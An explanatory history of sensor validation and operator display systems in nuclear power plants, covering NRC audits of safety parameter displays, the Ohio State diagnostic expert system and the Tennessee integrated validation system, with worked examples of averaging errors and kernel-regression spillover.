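Parity-space validation software reached the control room at Millstone 2 and 3, where Northeast Utilities installed it. According to the *User's guide for signal validation software*, the program ran in real time and had extra logic for measurements that were only partly redundant. The two plants had different sensors, safety logic and emergency procedures, so engineers had to apply the method differently at each. *Process computer replacement and implementation of SPDS requirements at Millstone 2* (Whitelaw, 1988) also includes data validation in its description of that plant's new display.

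There is little evidence of routine use beyond the fact that the software was installed. To judge whether it helped, an engineer would need to know how many bad sensors it caught over several years, how many good ones it rejected, and whether operators acted differently as a result, and installation is weak evidence of any of these.

Two later documents on the Millstone displays don't settle the question either, because both concern the whole display and neither isolates the effect of validation. The NRC's *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989), a letter to plant owners, listed Millstone 3 among 12 units with a fully satisfactory display. Millstone 2 was not on the list, but the NRC had not reviewed every plant. *Deviations from the Licensing Basis of the Safety Parameter Display System* (2000), by the plant's operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, reported that differences between the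 Millstone 2 display and its approved design basis were still unresolved.

Many utilities had already declared their displays operational before EPRI finished its software, and the NRC was beginning to inspect them.

### What the auditors found

In mid-1985 the NRC surveyed six operating plants to decide how thorough its later audits needed to be. It chose them to represent the main types of reactor and display. The evaluators examined documents and equipment at each site and interviewed operations staff. Orders or license conditions required five of the six to have a working SPDS, and all five had declared that they did. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports that the display was not operational at two of the five.

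Three of the six plants had serious problems with availability. Some systems broke down, while others ran but showed data so unreliable that the evaluators counted them as nonfunctional. These plants kept no logs of display performance, so the evaluators could not calculate a rate for either kind of failure. They relied on what users and technical staff told them, such as "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure."

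A display that often breaks down can still be useful if its failures are random. One that fails once a day on average has about a 91% chance of running through the 2.3 hours that coolant escaped at Three Mile Island. But failures may not be random. At one of the surveyed plants, the display took between three seconds and several minutes to respond, depending partly on how many other terminals were active. More people are likely to use the system in an emergency, so it could be slowest when operators need it most. The NRC had observed that users take a delay of more than ten seconds as a sign that the system has failed.

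The larger audit program that followed found similar problems. By 1988 the NRC had carried out about 50 audits. *Safety parameter display systems*, an article by an NRC staff member, reports that about 70% of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed to meet at least one basic requirement. However, the audits had uncovered no serious safety concerns.

In a broader review, *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989) looked at the displays for 57 reactor units. They judged the displays for 12 units adequately reliable and found nine systems that showed inaccurate information.

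A display could miss a requirement without showing anything false. One plant in the 1985 survey left out the remote radiation monitors that operators needed to follow one of the safety functions. The nine inaccurate systems are therefore more direct evidence of bad data reaching operators, but nine is probably an undercount. An auditor on a short visit can find a wrong value only if it is wrong during the visit and someone compares it with another source. Dividing nine by 57 wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because two units can share one system.

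### An average that hides a failure

Lapinsky and colleagues give an example of how a simple calculation can mislead. If a display averages three pressure sensors and one has failed high, the average gives operators no cause for concern until the true pressure has fallen below 1,100 psi.

The alarm limit in the example can be reconstructed if the failed sensor is assumed to read 3,000 psi, the top of its scale. When the two good sensors read 1,100, the average is

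(1,100 + 1,100 + 3,000) / 3 ≈ 1,733 psi

so the alarm would be set near 1,733. This figure depends on the assumed scale. If the scale ended at 2,500 psi, the limit would be about 1,567.

The table applies the reconstruction to pressures from the Three Mile Island accident, as if the plant had had such a display and faulty sensor.

| Time from start | True pressure (psi) | Displayed average (psi) |
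|---|---|---|
| 12–15 seconds | 2,205 | 2,470 |
| 2 minutes | 1,600 | 2,067 |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 | 1,900 |
| 20–60 minutes | 1,015 | 1,677 |

The alarm would have sounded within the first two minutes with three good sensors, but sometime after the sixth minute if one had failed high. By then, the operators had already stopped the first injection pump.

The error also affects anything calculated from the average. At 1,677 psi, water boils at about 612°F. With the hot leg at 550°F, the display would show a margin of about 62°F while the coolant was boiling, and the hypothetical "core cooling" box described earlier would stay green. The displayed margin would also exceed the 50°F that the NRC later required before operators stopped injection.

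Simple checks would catch this fault. The median of the three sensor readings is the true pressure in every row of the table. Comparing the sensors in pairs would isolate the failed one at once, since it differs from the others by hundreds of psi. Even a range check would flag a reading at the top of the scale.

If the sensor had instead failed low, at zero, the average at a normal pressure of 2,250 psi would be 1,500 psi, and the alarm would sound while nothing was wrong with the reactor. Operators would notice that fault quickly. An average is more dangerous when a sensor fails at a value that looks safe, because then no alarm sounds.

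### Other ways the data went wrong

Averaging also caused trouble at plants that combined level instruments calibrated for different water densities. Such an instrument typically infers the level from the weight of the water, and hot water weighs less than the same volume of cold water. Suppose, in round numbers, that cold water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter and hot water 600, and that a tank is half full of hot water. An instrument calibrated for hot water reads 50%, while one calibrated for cold water reads 30%. Their average, 40%, does not match the tank's actual level, even though both instruments are working.

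A validator that requires both instruments to agree will report a fault here. The remedy is a better measurement model. The cold-calibrated instrument shows only 0.6 of the true level in hot water, so the program can divide its 30% reading by 0.6 to recover 50%. The program would also have to adjust this factor as the water cooled.

Some displays marked readings near zero as invalid. This rejects readings from a sensor that has lost power, but it also discards correct readings when a flow has stopped, just as the computer at Three Mile Island discarded high core temperatures. Many industrial transmitters avoid the ambiguity by sending a current of 4 milliamperes for zero, so that no current means a failed instrument. If a signal lacks this feature, a program can check whether the pump is running before rejecting a zero flow reading.

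At some plants, staff could type in a value, and the display did not distinguish it from a measurement. If someone enters a level of 50% because the gauge is out for repair, the screen will still show 50% as the tank drains. The value passes any range check, and if the program compares it with other sensors' readings, it can even help cause the program to reject a correct one.

Some displays also used the same visual cue for "invalid" and "abnormal". Operators need to check another instrument when a reading is invalid, but they may need to act on the plant immediately when it is abnormal. An operator who has seen the cue many times because of bad sensors will probably blame another bad sensor when the plant has a real problem. The NRC also recommended displays with patterns that distort as the plant approaches an unsafe condition, but a failed sensor can distort the pattern too unless the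 designer shows bad data differently.

Validating sensors would not have solved all these problems. In the 1985 survey, most of the misleading indications came from software that staff had not kept up to date. Plants changed their alarm limits without updating the display, and did not routinely check the display's calibration. For example, if engineers raised a low-pressure alarm from 1,700 to 1,800 psi but left 1,700 in the display's software, a pressure of 1,750 psi would set off the alarm on the main panel while the display showed a normal status. A parity-space program would accept the reading because every sensor was correct, but the displayed status would still be wrong.

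One plant had put its display into service before the software was finished, and programmers were still correcting it while operators were supposed to rely on it. The survey also found that five of the six plants had problems with documentation, testing or control of software changes. A plant that doesn't control changes to its display cannot be sure that its validation software is still correct.

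### Operators who stopped looking

Some operators told the evaluators that they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. The problem appeared worse at plants where operators had not been actively involved in the design. At one plant, people outside the control room had routinely changed or interrupted the display without the crew's knowledge or consent.

The NRC wrote that operators "justifiably" avoided the unreliable systems, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a display gives false alarms for a total of half an hour each week, and a real emergency lasting three hours occurs once in ten years. Over those ten years, the display gives 260 hours of false alarms and three hours of true ones. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right for about 99% of the alarm time, but wrong during the kind of emergency for which the NRC required the display.

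In some cases the NRC told plants to switch the display off, even though it had wanted the system installed quickly. This followed from the weaker standard it had set. Operators had procedures and training for working without the display, but no comparable protection against a working display that showed incorrect information.

### Was the display only an aid?

At one surveyed plant, several senior managers said the SPDS was "only an aid" and that its use was entirely optional, whatever the condition of the plant. The operations staff did not know who, if anyone, was supposed to watch it.

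The managers' position had some support. The NRC described the display as an aid that supplemented the required instruments, and for that reason exempted it from the rules for safety equipment. Every plant had to be able to handle an accident without the display. The audits also uncovered no serious safety concerns, which suggests that the ordinary instruments were still adequate when the display was not.

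Operators can do without an aid only if they know when to disregard it. A display that wrongly shows a safe condition can delay their response or support a mistaken diagnosis, even with correct gauges nearby. At Three Mile Island, the crew had correct readings and explained them away. The NRC's binding requirement allowed operators to work without the display when necessary, but it didn't allow plants to leave the display showing unreliable data.

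Some plants also used the safety parameter display system to send data to the technical support center and the emergency operations facility, where engineers and managers assist the operators during an accident. People there cannot check a suspicious number against the main control room panel. The NRC considered misleading data most critical at these plants.

Treating the display as optional may also have helped make it useless. At another plant, the evaluators found that management was uninterested in an "obviously useless system" and that nobody was assigned to correct it. If no one maintains the alarm limits and calibration, the data get worse and operators stop looking at the display, which gives managers even less reason to pay for repairs.

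In April 1989 the NRC gave most plant owners 90 days to certify that their displays met the requirements, commit to a schedule for modifying them, or explain why they could do neither. Owners had to keep a completed checklist and photographs of the display as evidence. The NRC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours of work, which is enough time to photograph a screen and review its design but too little to find a slowly drifting sensor or learn whether operators trust the display.

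## The Ohio State expert system, 1987: checking data during diagnosis

Computer scientists and nuclear engineers at Ohio State University built a program that began diagnosing the plant with the available readings, then used its tentative diagnosis to identify suspect ones. The validation programs described so far instead check readings before anyone interprets them.

Chandrasekaran and Punch explain the method in *Data Validation During Diagnosis, A Step Beyond Traditional Sensor Validation* (1987). In *An Expert System for Sensor Data Validation and Malfunction Detection* (1987), Hashemi, Hajek and Miller describe a version for a boiling water reactor. The program was an expert system, software that applies facts and rules of thumb collected from human specialists.

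### Programs that trusted their readings

Chandrasekaran and Punch say that most artificial intelligence research on diagnosis assumed that the observations given to a program were reliable, though they offer no count of programs to support this. Researchers certainly knew about the problem of unreliable data. In *Organization of expert systems*, a tutorial for designers, Stefik (1982) had already named erroneous data as a key difficulty.

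Handling bad data was much harder than recognizing the problem. Scarl's *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, a spacecraft paper in NASA's collection, gives a typical diagnostic rule. If sensor A reads zero, B reads between 100 and 150, C reads above 10 and D is on, then component E is probably broken. One bad sensor among the four can make the conclusion wrong. A designer can add rules that test the sensors first, but each sensor needs a separate rule for every way of exposing its failure. Scarl reports that designers rarely attempted this for complex systems, and that serious attempts failed because there were too many cases to analyze, program and check.

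REACTOR, an early expert system for nuclear plants, combined two strategies for diagnosing accidents in pressurized water reactors. EG&G Idaho was still developing it when Nelson (1982) described it in *REACTOR*. An event-oriented strategy identifies the accident, such as a broken pipe. A function-oriented strategy checks whether the plant is still performing essential functions, such as cooling the core. The second strategy is useful when the program cannot identify the accident, because operators can cool the core without knowing which pipe broke. But by itself it does not protect against misleading readings. At Three Mile Island, a program that judged the coolant supply by the pressurizer level would have concluded, as the crew did, that there was too much coolant.

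EG&G Idaho later tested a related aid. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984) compares operators who used the aid in simulated accidents with operators who did not, and reports that a computer simulation of the reactor supplied the aid's readings. Simulated readings are correct unless the experimenters deliberately corrupt them, so a test like this mainly measures how good the advice is when the data are correct.

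### A reading that does not fit

Chandrasekaran and Punch argue that redundant sensors are expensive and that a single cause can still disable several of them, especially in a severe malfunction. They add that human experts often reach the right diagnosis even when some of their data are wrong or missing. The Ohio State method imitates these experts.

Their example is a closed vessel with a cooling system and a pressure relief system. The temperature reading is high, but the pressure reading is normal. The cooling system's sensors look normal, while the relief valve's sensors indicate a malfunction. This evidence points to a failed relief system, but such a failure should have made the pressure high. Chandrasekaran and Punch conclude that the relief system has failed and that the pressure sensor is also wrong.

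Another explanation is that the relief valve is fine, and that its sensors and the temperature sensor are wrong. The pressure of a gas in a closed vessel rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, so a high temperature reading and a normal pressure reading cannot both be right, but this law doesn't show which one is wrong.

The better explanation depends on how often each part fails. Suppose the relief valve fails in 1 case in 1,000 and each sensor in 1 case in 100. The diagnosis Chandrasekaran and Punch chose, that the valve and the pressure sensor both failed, then occurs in 1 case in 100,000. If the valve has only one sensor, the alternative is that this sensor and the temperature sensor both failed, which occurs in 1 case in 10,000 and is ten times more likely. If the valve has two sensors that fail independently, the alternative requires three wrong sensors and is ten times less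 likely than the chosen diagnosis.

A diagnostic program by de Kleer and Williams (1987) handles several simultaneous faults using each component's failure probability. It also looks for the next measurement that should identify the faulty components soonest. For the vessel, a second pressure gauge would be a good choice because it should read high under one explanation and normal under the other.

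### The case for checking first

The main reason to validate readings before diagnosis is that the check doesn't depend on the diagnosis. A parity-space program calculates the same disagreement between readings whether the operators suspect a leak, a closed valve or nothing. If the validated readings then support a diagnosis, they are evidence for it because they were selected without using it. If a diagnosis is used to decide which readings to keep, some of their agreement with it comes from that selection.

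Validating readings before diagnosis also has practical advantages. Engineers can test the validator separately, and the same validated readings can serve displays, controls and several diagnostic aids. Comparing like sensors doesn't require a list of possible accidents, so it still works in an accident nobody foresaw. Combustion Engineering and the University of Tennessee kept this order even when they used an expert system to combine several validation tests.

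However, a check is fully independent of the diagnosis only when it compares sensors of the same type. Analytic redundancy always depends on an assumption about the plant's condition. A model that assumes the coolant is liquid has, in effect, already ruled out one diagnosis, and could therefore have rejected the working level gauge at Three Mile Island. A program that tests for several possible accidents might detect that the assumption is wrong.

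Hashemi and colleagues first used ordinary validation to catch gross failures such as short circuits and broken connectors. They then used the diagnosis as a second check, to look for slow drift and common-cause faults that comparing similar sensors can miss.

### How the program questions a reading

The program arranges possible malfunctions in a tree, with general ones above more specific ones. In the vessel example, "pressure system failure" is above "relief valve failure". For each malfunction, the program compares the readings with patterns that experts have written and assigns a score from −3 (definitely not present) to +3 (definitely present).

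A score of +2 or +3 makes the program examine the more specific malfunctions on that branch. A score of −2 or −3 makes it ignore the branch until later. If the score is between −1 and +1, the program continues down the branch only if it receives more data or finds no firm conclusion elsewhere.

The patterns are rows in a table, and the program uses the first row that matches. Three of the rows for an open relief valve in the boiling water reactor are:

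| Valve indication | Pool temperature | Temperature trend | Pool level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | Rising | High | 3 |
| Closed or unknown | High | Rising | High | 3* |
| Closed or unknown | Normal | Rising | Any | 1* |

The pool is the suppression pool, which receives steam from the relief valves. The star means at least one reading does not fit the expected pattern. In the second row, the pool's state is enough for a full score even though the lamp indicates a closed valve, and the program lists the lamp's reading as suspicious.

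A diagnosis higher in the tree can also create expectations. Once the program has accepted a pressure system failure, it expects an abnormal pressure when it examines the relief valve and can treat a normal reading as questionable.

For each malfunction, the designers use only the relevant readings, and experts include only the conflicts they consider plausible, so nobody has to write a row for every possible combination of readings. However, the program cannot flag a reading as doubtful in a situation the experts left out.

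A star does not prove that a sensor has failed. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the expectation itself may be out of date. For example, a large leak normally lowers the water level in the reactor vessel, but the level rises again once the emergency pumps refill it. If the program's expected level is still low, it would then flag a correct reading as suspect.

To resolve the conflict, the program uses other evidence, such as calculations or readings of related quantities. The designers rank these sources for each sensor so that the program can try the easiest to use or most reliable first. In the version Chandrasekaran and Punch describe, the program can also run extra hardware checks on the sensor. If the conflict remains, the program shows it to the user and lists every malfunction whose score used the doubtful reading.

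The program then corrects the data and runs the diagnosis again. It stops when no reading is suspicious or when the user accepts the answer.

### A closed steam line and two wrong indications

Hashemi and colleagues demonstrate the program on an accident that begins when the main steam isolation valves close by mistake. The safety relief valves should then open and close repeatedly to control the pressure in the reactor vessel, but one of them sticks open.

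In the scenario, both position indications have also failed. The control board lights stay as they were before the accident, showing the isolation valves as open and the relief valve as closed. The false relief valve indication resembles the misleading lamp at Three Mile Island.

On the first run, the program gave 0* to both a loss-of-coolant accident and closed isolation valves. It gave 3* to a turbine control valve in the wrong position, which was not one of the faults in the scenario. The mistake is understandable because closing the control valves, which admit steam to the turbine, reduces electrical output, just as closing the isolation valves does. Since the isolation valves appeared to be open, the control valves were the obvious explanation. Under the scoring rules, a firm conclusion about the control valve could also have kept the program from looking further into the two malfunctions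 that scored zero.

The stars prompted it to check both indications against other measurements.

| Indication | Other measurements used | What they should show |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve closed | Pool temperature at different points; pressure in the pipe from the valve to the pool | Warmer water near the valve's outlet; steam pressure in the pipe |
| Isolation valves open | Steam flow; vessel pressure; electrical output | No flow to the turbine; an initial rise in pressure; a loss of output |

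The program replaced both false positions in its database and ran again. The second diagnosis matched the scenario, and no reading remained suspicious.

Some of these measurements are better evidence than others. Electrical output cannot show whether the isolation valves or the turbine control valves have closed, because closing either set stops the turbine. Steam flow can help, because bypass valves can still carry some steam to the condenser when only the control valves are closed. A warm pool does not prove that a relief valve is stuck open, because these valves are supposed to open in this accident. Pressure that persists in one valve's pipe after the valve should have closed is stronger evidence.

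The demonstration shows that the method can recover from two wrong indications if the right backup readings are available and correct. It provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a real plant. Hashemi and colleagues chose the faults, wrote the expectations in advance and selected the backup measurements. Their model was a simplified reactor based on documents for the Perry plant in Ohio. Chandrasekaran and Punch mention other scenarios with conflicting data, but neither paper gives a success rate or counts how many good readings the program rejected.

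The group later recorded simulated accidents on Perry's training simulator, searched the recordings for signs of each fault, and wrote those signs into the program (Hajek, Miller and colleagues, 1988, *A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant Fault*). They then ran the program to refine the expected signs. The simulated accidents were more realistic than scenarios invented at a desk, but good results on them would not show how the program handles new accidents.

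### When the diagnosis changes the data

With this method, the program may discard a reading that would have refuted its favored diagnosis. The 1987 demonstration avoided this risk by using other measurements to correct the lights. In the 1988 version described by Hajek and colleagues, the program changes a questionable reading to a value consistent with the diagnosis, then runs again.

In the paper's example, a valve opens by mistake and diverts feedwater into a recirculation line, so the water level in the reactor vessel falls. The level controller has also failed and doesn't increase the feedwater flow, and the flow sensor in the recirculation line is broken. The program gave the open valve a score of 3*. Either the flow sensor or a tank's level sensor could have caused the star, and the program changed the flow reading because it read its table from the top down. On the second run, the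 score was 3 without a star.

The star was bound to disappear on the second run, because the program had inserted the value the diagnosis required. The diagnosis was right this time. But if the valve had been closed and the flow sensor correct, the program would have overwritten a true value based on the same readings, and the star would still have disappeared.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much false confidence this can create. Suppose two diagnoses start equally likely, and the program has five independent readings. The first diagnosis predicts that all five will be high, and the second that all five will be low. Each reading is correct 80% of the time, so it favors the diagnosis it matches by 4 to 1. Three readings are high and two are low.

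| What the program does with the two low readings | Odds for the first diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 4³ / 4² = 4 | 80% |
| Discards them | 4³ = 64 | 98.5% |
| Changes them to high | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 99.9% |

The plant and the sensors are the same in all three rows. A probability of 98.5% would be justified if separate evidence had shown that the two low readings were false. The 99.9% figure is never justified, because it is based partly on two measurements that nobody made.

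Hashemi and colleagues considered marking a faulty reading as "unknown" instead of replacing it. They chose replacement because it was easier to program, and argued that both methods must give the same diagnosis because a plant can be in only one state at a time. That argument is wrong because the program's diagnosis depends on the evidence it has, and an invented reading can make weak evidence look strong.

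Overwriting a reading can also interfere with emergency procedures. In the 1988 design, the diagnostic program shared one database with a program that watched for abnormal conditions and another that guided operators through procedures. Emergency procedures took priority whenever the plant met their entry conditions, whatever the diagnosis. This was a sensible protection against a wrong diagnosis, but if the diagnostic program changed a correct low-level reading to normal, it could erase the condition that should have started an emergency procedure. Keeping the original reading beside the corrected one would reduce this risk.

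Misra (1994) tested how many bad sensors it takes to mislead a different diagnostic program that compares alarms with a model of how failures spread. The program looks for the failure with the most alarms for it and the fewest against it. If it accepts a failure that should have set off an alarm that stayed silent, it treats that alarm's sensor as failed.

The test simulated a water purifier for a space station. Misra made the pump fail and then prevented some of the pressure sensors downstream from reporting the drop in pressure. When one, two or three sensors failed to report the drop, the program correctly identified the pump and the bad sensors. With four, it concluded that the pump and the four bad sensors were working and that the pressure sensor and flow meter at the pump were faulty, although both were correct. The loss of a single power supply could stop all four sensors from reporting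 the drop.

### Suspect sensors and shared causes

Hashemi and colleagues included a rule that the program should not use one suspicious sensor to validate another, which would be a kind of circular reasoning. In the demonstration, the program could not use the relief valve's light to confirm the isolation valves' light, because both were under suspicion.

The rule helps only if the program lists the right sensors. The program never flags a false reading that happens to fit the diagnosis, so it may use that reading to reject a true one. The rule also becomes harder to follow as the program flags more readings, because fewer remain to check them against.

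They also go too far in claiming that comparing unlike sensors means common-cause faults and drift "are no longer problems". Unlike sensors protect against a cause that affects only one type of instrument, such as a mistake in calibrating several pressure gauges. But the short circuit at Crystal River corrupted readings of temperatures, flows and a pressure together. Chandrasekaran and Punch say, more carefully, that different kinds of sensors reduce some common faults.

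Suppose instead that the isolation valves are open and their light is correct, but the power supply shared by the steam flow and electrical output signals fails. Both readings drop to zero, as they would if the valves had closed. The program could reject the light and diagnose a closure that never happened. A record of which signals share a supply might prevent this mistake, as might an independent pressure reading, since the vessel pressure would not have risen.

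Drift remains a problem too, because the program's patterns use broad categories such as "normal" and "high". If "high" begins at 95°F, a sensor that reads 4°F too low will show 93°F, which is "normal", when the true temperature is 97°F. At 110°F, the same sensor would still give the right category. The program tends to detect drift only when it puts a reading in the wrong category, which might not happen until an accident is under way.

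### Reasoning from a causal model

Scarl gives the program a working model of the system instead of a list of fault patterns. The model describes how each component's output depends on its inputs and how the components are connected. The program uses it to predict every sensor reading and starts a diagnosis when an actual reading doesn't match the prediction. Hassberger and Lee (1989) also used hypothesis and test in an expert system for nuclear plants.

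When a reading doesn't match its prediction, Scarl's method traces the connections backward to find every component that could be responsible, always including the sensor itself. For each component, the program predicts what the other sensors should show if that component had failed, and rules it out if their readings contradict the prediction. The program treats a sensor like any other component, so it needs no special rules for sensors.

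The advantage is clearest after a sensor has failed. For four identical sensors, Scarl counts 48 rules that a designer would have to write:

- 1 to confirm that all four agree
- 4 to identify which one is faulty
- 15 to replace the first rule for every possible combination of broken sensors
- 28 to replace the other four rules when some of the remaining sensors are broken

A model needs only four descriptions, one per sensor, and the program ignores any sensor that has failed. This may leave more possible faults on the list, but it will not make the program reject the true one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rule-based programs, since a designer could write one general procedure that skips failed sensors. Scarl acknowledges that real programs would combine repeated rules in some way.

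A causal model can also handle common-cause faults if it includes the shared equipment. Scarl notes that a program that assumes no more than one fault at a time will clear two sensors that both disagree with the model, because no single sensor failure could explain both readings. At Crystal River, the program would then have looked for a common source, and it could have found the power supply if the model included it. With a model of only pipes, pumps and valves, it would have looked for a plant failure to explain the false readings.

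The method also depends on the model being correct, which Scarl assumes. Misra (1994), in *Sensor-Based Diagnosis of Dynamical Systems*, warns that a major fault can make a model invalid. After a large leak, a model that includes the emergency pumps can correctly predict that the water level will recover, whereas a fixed pattern would still specify a low level. But the model's predictions will be wrong if the leak causes something it leaves out, such as the boiling at Three Mile Island.

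## The Tennessee validation system and the learned calibration monitors that followed

The Ohio State program used a tentative diagnosis to decide which readings to doubt. Between 1986 and 1989, the University of Tennessee and Combustion Engineering built a system that checked readings before any diagnosis. It ran several different tests on the same signals in parallel, then combined the results. *An integrated approach for signal validation in nuclear power plants*, a 1987 conference paper from the project, lists five modules:

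- a consistency check that compares sensors measuring the same quantity
- a model of the small fluctuations in the signals, which looks for abnormal behavior
- equations fitted to plant data, which predict one signal from others and so supply an extra value to compare with the sensors
- a detector of sudden jumps, brief pulses and noise
- an expert system that imitates the way an operator judges a sensor

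The researchers were mainly concerned with steady operation and slow degradation, although they expected the modules to work in other conditions too.

### Judging one sensor in several ways

*Development of an expert system for signal validation* describes how the last module checked for a wrong average, a wrong noise level, and a wrong response to plant disturbances. For each problem, the program compared the sensor with others measuring the same quantity, then with a prediction of how it should behave.

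The noise test can catch a stuck flow meter while the plant is steady, before the flow changes and the reading becomes wrong. A working meter's signal always fluctuates a little with the flow, but the signal may go almost flat when the meter sticks.

The researchers tested the expert system on recorded data from 12 sensors on a steam generator at a commercial plant, and it detected all three kinds of problem. This shows that the system's tests can work, but 12 sensors are too few to measure how often it would reject a good sensor.

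A doctoral thesis from the project, *Comprehensive signal validation for nuclear power plants*, explains how the system combined its modules. Each module gave a signal a confidence factor instead of passing or failing it. Suppose a residual below 1% gives full confidence, one above 3% gives none, and confidence falls steadily in between. A residual of 2% then gives a confidence factor of 0.5. A program called the System Executive used the results from all the modules to make the final decision about each signal.

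Graded scores distinguish residuals that a fixed limit treats the same, such as 0.1% and 1.9% under a limit of 2%. Agreement among modules is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share inputs. If two modules use the same wrong steam flow to predict feedwater flow, both will rate a good feedwater meter as suspect.

By 1989 the researchers had the complete system running on a workstation. According to *Development of an integrated signal validation system*, they applied it to data from a pressurized water reactor and from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled research reactor in Idaho. The project's final report, *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*, says the most difficult task was distinguishing changes in the plant from instrument faults.

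### Checking several variables together

The researchers extended the consistency check to address that problem. *Generalized consistency checking of multivariable redundant measurements (GCCM) and common-mode failure detection* describes the new version, which checked all the variables in a subsystem at once. It compared the sensors for each variable with one another and with a model's predicted value.

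This helps if, for example, a technician's mistake makes every feedwater meter read 5% high while the steam flow and reactor power instruments read correctly.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Feedwater meters with one another | Agree |
| Feedwater flow with the value predicted from steam flow | 5% apart |
| Feedwater flow with the value predicted from reactor power | 5% apart |
| Steam flow with the value predicted from reactor power | Agree |

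Every disagreement involves feedwater, so the feedwater meters are the most likely cause. If the plant had raised its power by 5%, all three variables would have risen together and every comparison would have agreed. But as in the 1981 design, a leak downstream of the feedwater meters would look the same as bad meters.

*Signal validation in nuclear power plants using redundant measurements* claims that its method can detect a common cause that makes most of the sensors for more than one variable fail at the same time. The evidence comes from numerical experiments, in which researchers choose the faults.

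Detecting such a fault is easier than isolating it. If the feedwater and steam flow meters all read 5% high, they agree with each other and disagree with reactor power. A power measurement reading 5% low would look almost the same, and it requires only one bad variable instead of two. The program would need more evidence, such as the generator's electrical output, to tell the two cases apart. *Signal validation using simultaneous consistency checking of multivariable measurements* states that the method needed a systematic sensitivity test to make it more reliable.

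### From physical laws to recorded experience

The 1981 steam-generator study predicted feedwater flow from a physical law, the balance of water entering and leaving. The Tennessee researchers also used empirical models, which a computer fits to recorded plant data. Holbert and Upadhyaya (1994), in *Empirical Process Modeling Technique for Signal Validation*, developed an automatic procedure for generating these models.

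With an empirical model, engineers don't have to write equations for every pipe and pump, and the model includes peculiarities of the plant that a general equation would miss. But it also learns the errors in its data. If a feedwater meter read 2% high throughout the recordings, the model predicts a value 2% too high, so the residual is zero. A physical balance could expose that error, and could also apply in conditions the plant had never experienced, provided its assumptions still held.

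The Tennessee project took the idea of recorded experience furthest in its process hypercube method. *Process hypercube comparison for signal validation* describes the hypercube as a histogram with one dimension for each signal. The program divides each signal's range into intervals, and each combination of intervals forms a cell. The program then records which cells the plant occupies during normal operation.

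Suppose reactor power, steam flow and feedwater flow normally rise and fall together, and each interval covers 5% of full power. Power and steam flow now read 92%, while feedwater flow reads 97%. The plant has never been in the cell for that combination, so the program assumes that one signal is wrong. Without feedwater flow, the other two readings match a cell the plant has been in before. Leaving out power or steam flow instead gives no match. The program therefore rejects the feedwater reading and estimates the true value from the matching cell.

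If many signals seem wrong, the program classifies the plant itself as being in an abnormal condition. This is a useful safeguard in an accident, but a lost power supply can also make many signals wrong, and an accident can begin with just one unusual reading. Small errors can also go undetected because a reading that drifts from 91% to 94% stays in the same cell.

### A small kernel-regression model

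Kernel regression avoids the sharp boundaries between cells. The program stores examples of past plant states and compares the current readings with each one. Its estimate is an average of the stored states, weighted toward those closest to the current readings.

In this invented example, the three signals are again reactor power, steam flow and feedwater flow, each as a percentage of its value at full power. The program has stored three normal states, at 80%, 90% and 100%, and all three signals are equal in each. The weight of a stored state is

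weight = exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

where *d*² is the sum of the squared differences between the current readings and the stored ones. The width *h* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and here it is 10.

If all three signals correctly read 90, the state at 90% has a weight of 1 and the other two have weights of 0.22 each. The weighted average of the three states is 90 for every signal, so all the residuals are zero.

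### Spillover

Now suppose the feedwater meter has drifted to 96, although the true value is still 90.

| Stored state | *d*² | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 + 100 + 256 = 456 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0 + 0 + 36 = 36 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 100 + 100 + 16 = 216 | 0.34 |

The weighted average rises to 91.9, and because the signals are equal in every stored state, this is the estimate for all three.

| Signal | Reading | Estimate | Residual |
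|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 90 | 91.9 | −1.9 |
| Steam flow | 90 | 91.9 | −1.9 |
| Feedwater flow | 96 | 91.9 | +4.1 |

The feedwater meter's error has shifted the estimates of two healthy signals, which now appear to read low, an effect called spillover. It has also shifted the meter's own estimate, so the meter's residual is only 4.1 although its error is 6. With an alarm limit of 1.5, the program would flag all three sensors.

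The largest residual still identifies the faulty sensor, but it can identify the wrong one if two sensors share a fault. If the steam flow meter also reads 96, the estimate becomes 93.7. The two faulty meters have residuals of +2.3, and the correct power reading has a residual of −3.7. A program that rejects the signal with the largest residual would discard the only correct reading.

A smaller width reduces spillover in this example but can produce residuals when every sensor is correct. With *h* at 5, the single faulty meter moves the healthy estimates by only 0.3. But if the plant runs at 93% with no faulty sensors, the estimate is 90.8, because the model stays too close to the stored state at 90%. All three signals then have residuals of 2.2.

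Storing more states fills this gap, but the spillover then returns. With closely spaced states, the estimate for readings of 90, 90 and 96 is near 92, their average, whatever the width. Adding related signals helps more. With ten signals that all move together, one meter reading 6 too high shifts the estimate by about 0.6.

### Tracing several apparent faults to one sensor

Spillover makes several sensors look faulty when only one may be. *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 2013; first published in 1996) describes a way to identify the faulty sensor from the pattern of apparent faults.

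One validation method used a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend directly on which others, with probabilities for those dependencies. In the simplest example, a gas turbine with four sensors, electrical output is linked to temperature and pressure, and temperature is also linked to fuel supply. The program predicts each reading only from the sensors linked to it, so a faulty sensor can affect only its own check and those of the sensors directly linked to it.

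| Sensor that has failed | Sensors that appear faulty |
|---|---|
| Output | Output, temperature, pressure |
| Temperature | Output, temperature, fuel |
| Pressure | Output, pressure |
| Fuel | Temperature, fuel |

If a wire to the temperature sensor breaks, the output, temperature and fuel sensors all fail their checks. The pressure sensor passes, because the program predicts pressure from output alone. That pattern matches only the second row, so the program traces all three apparent faults to the temperature sensor.

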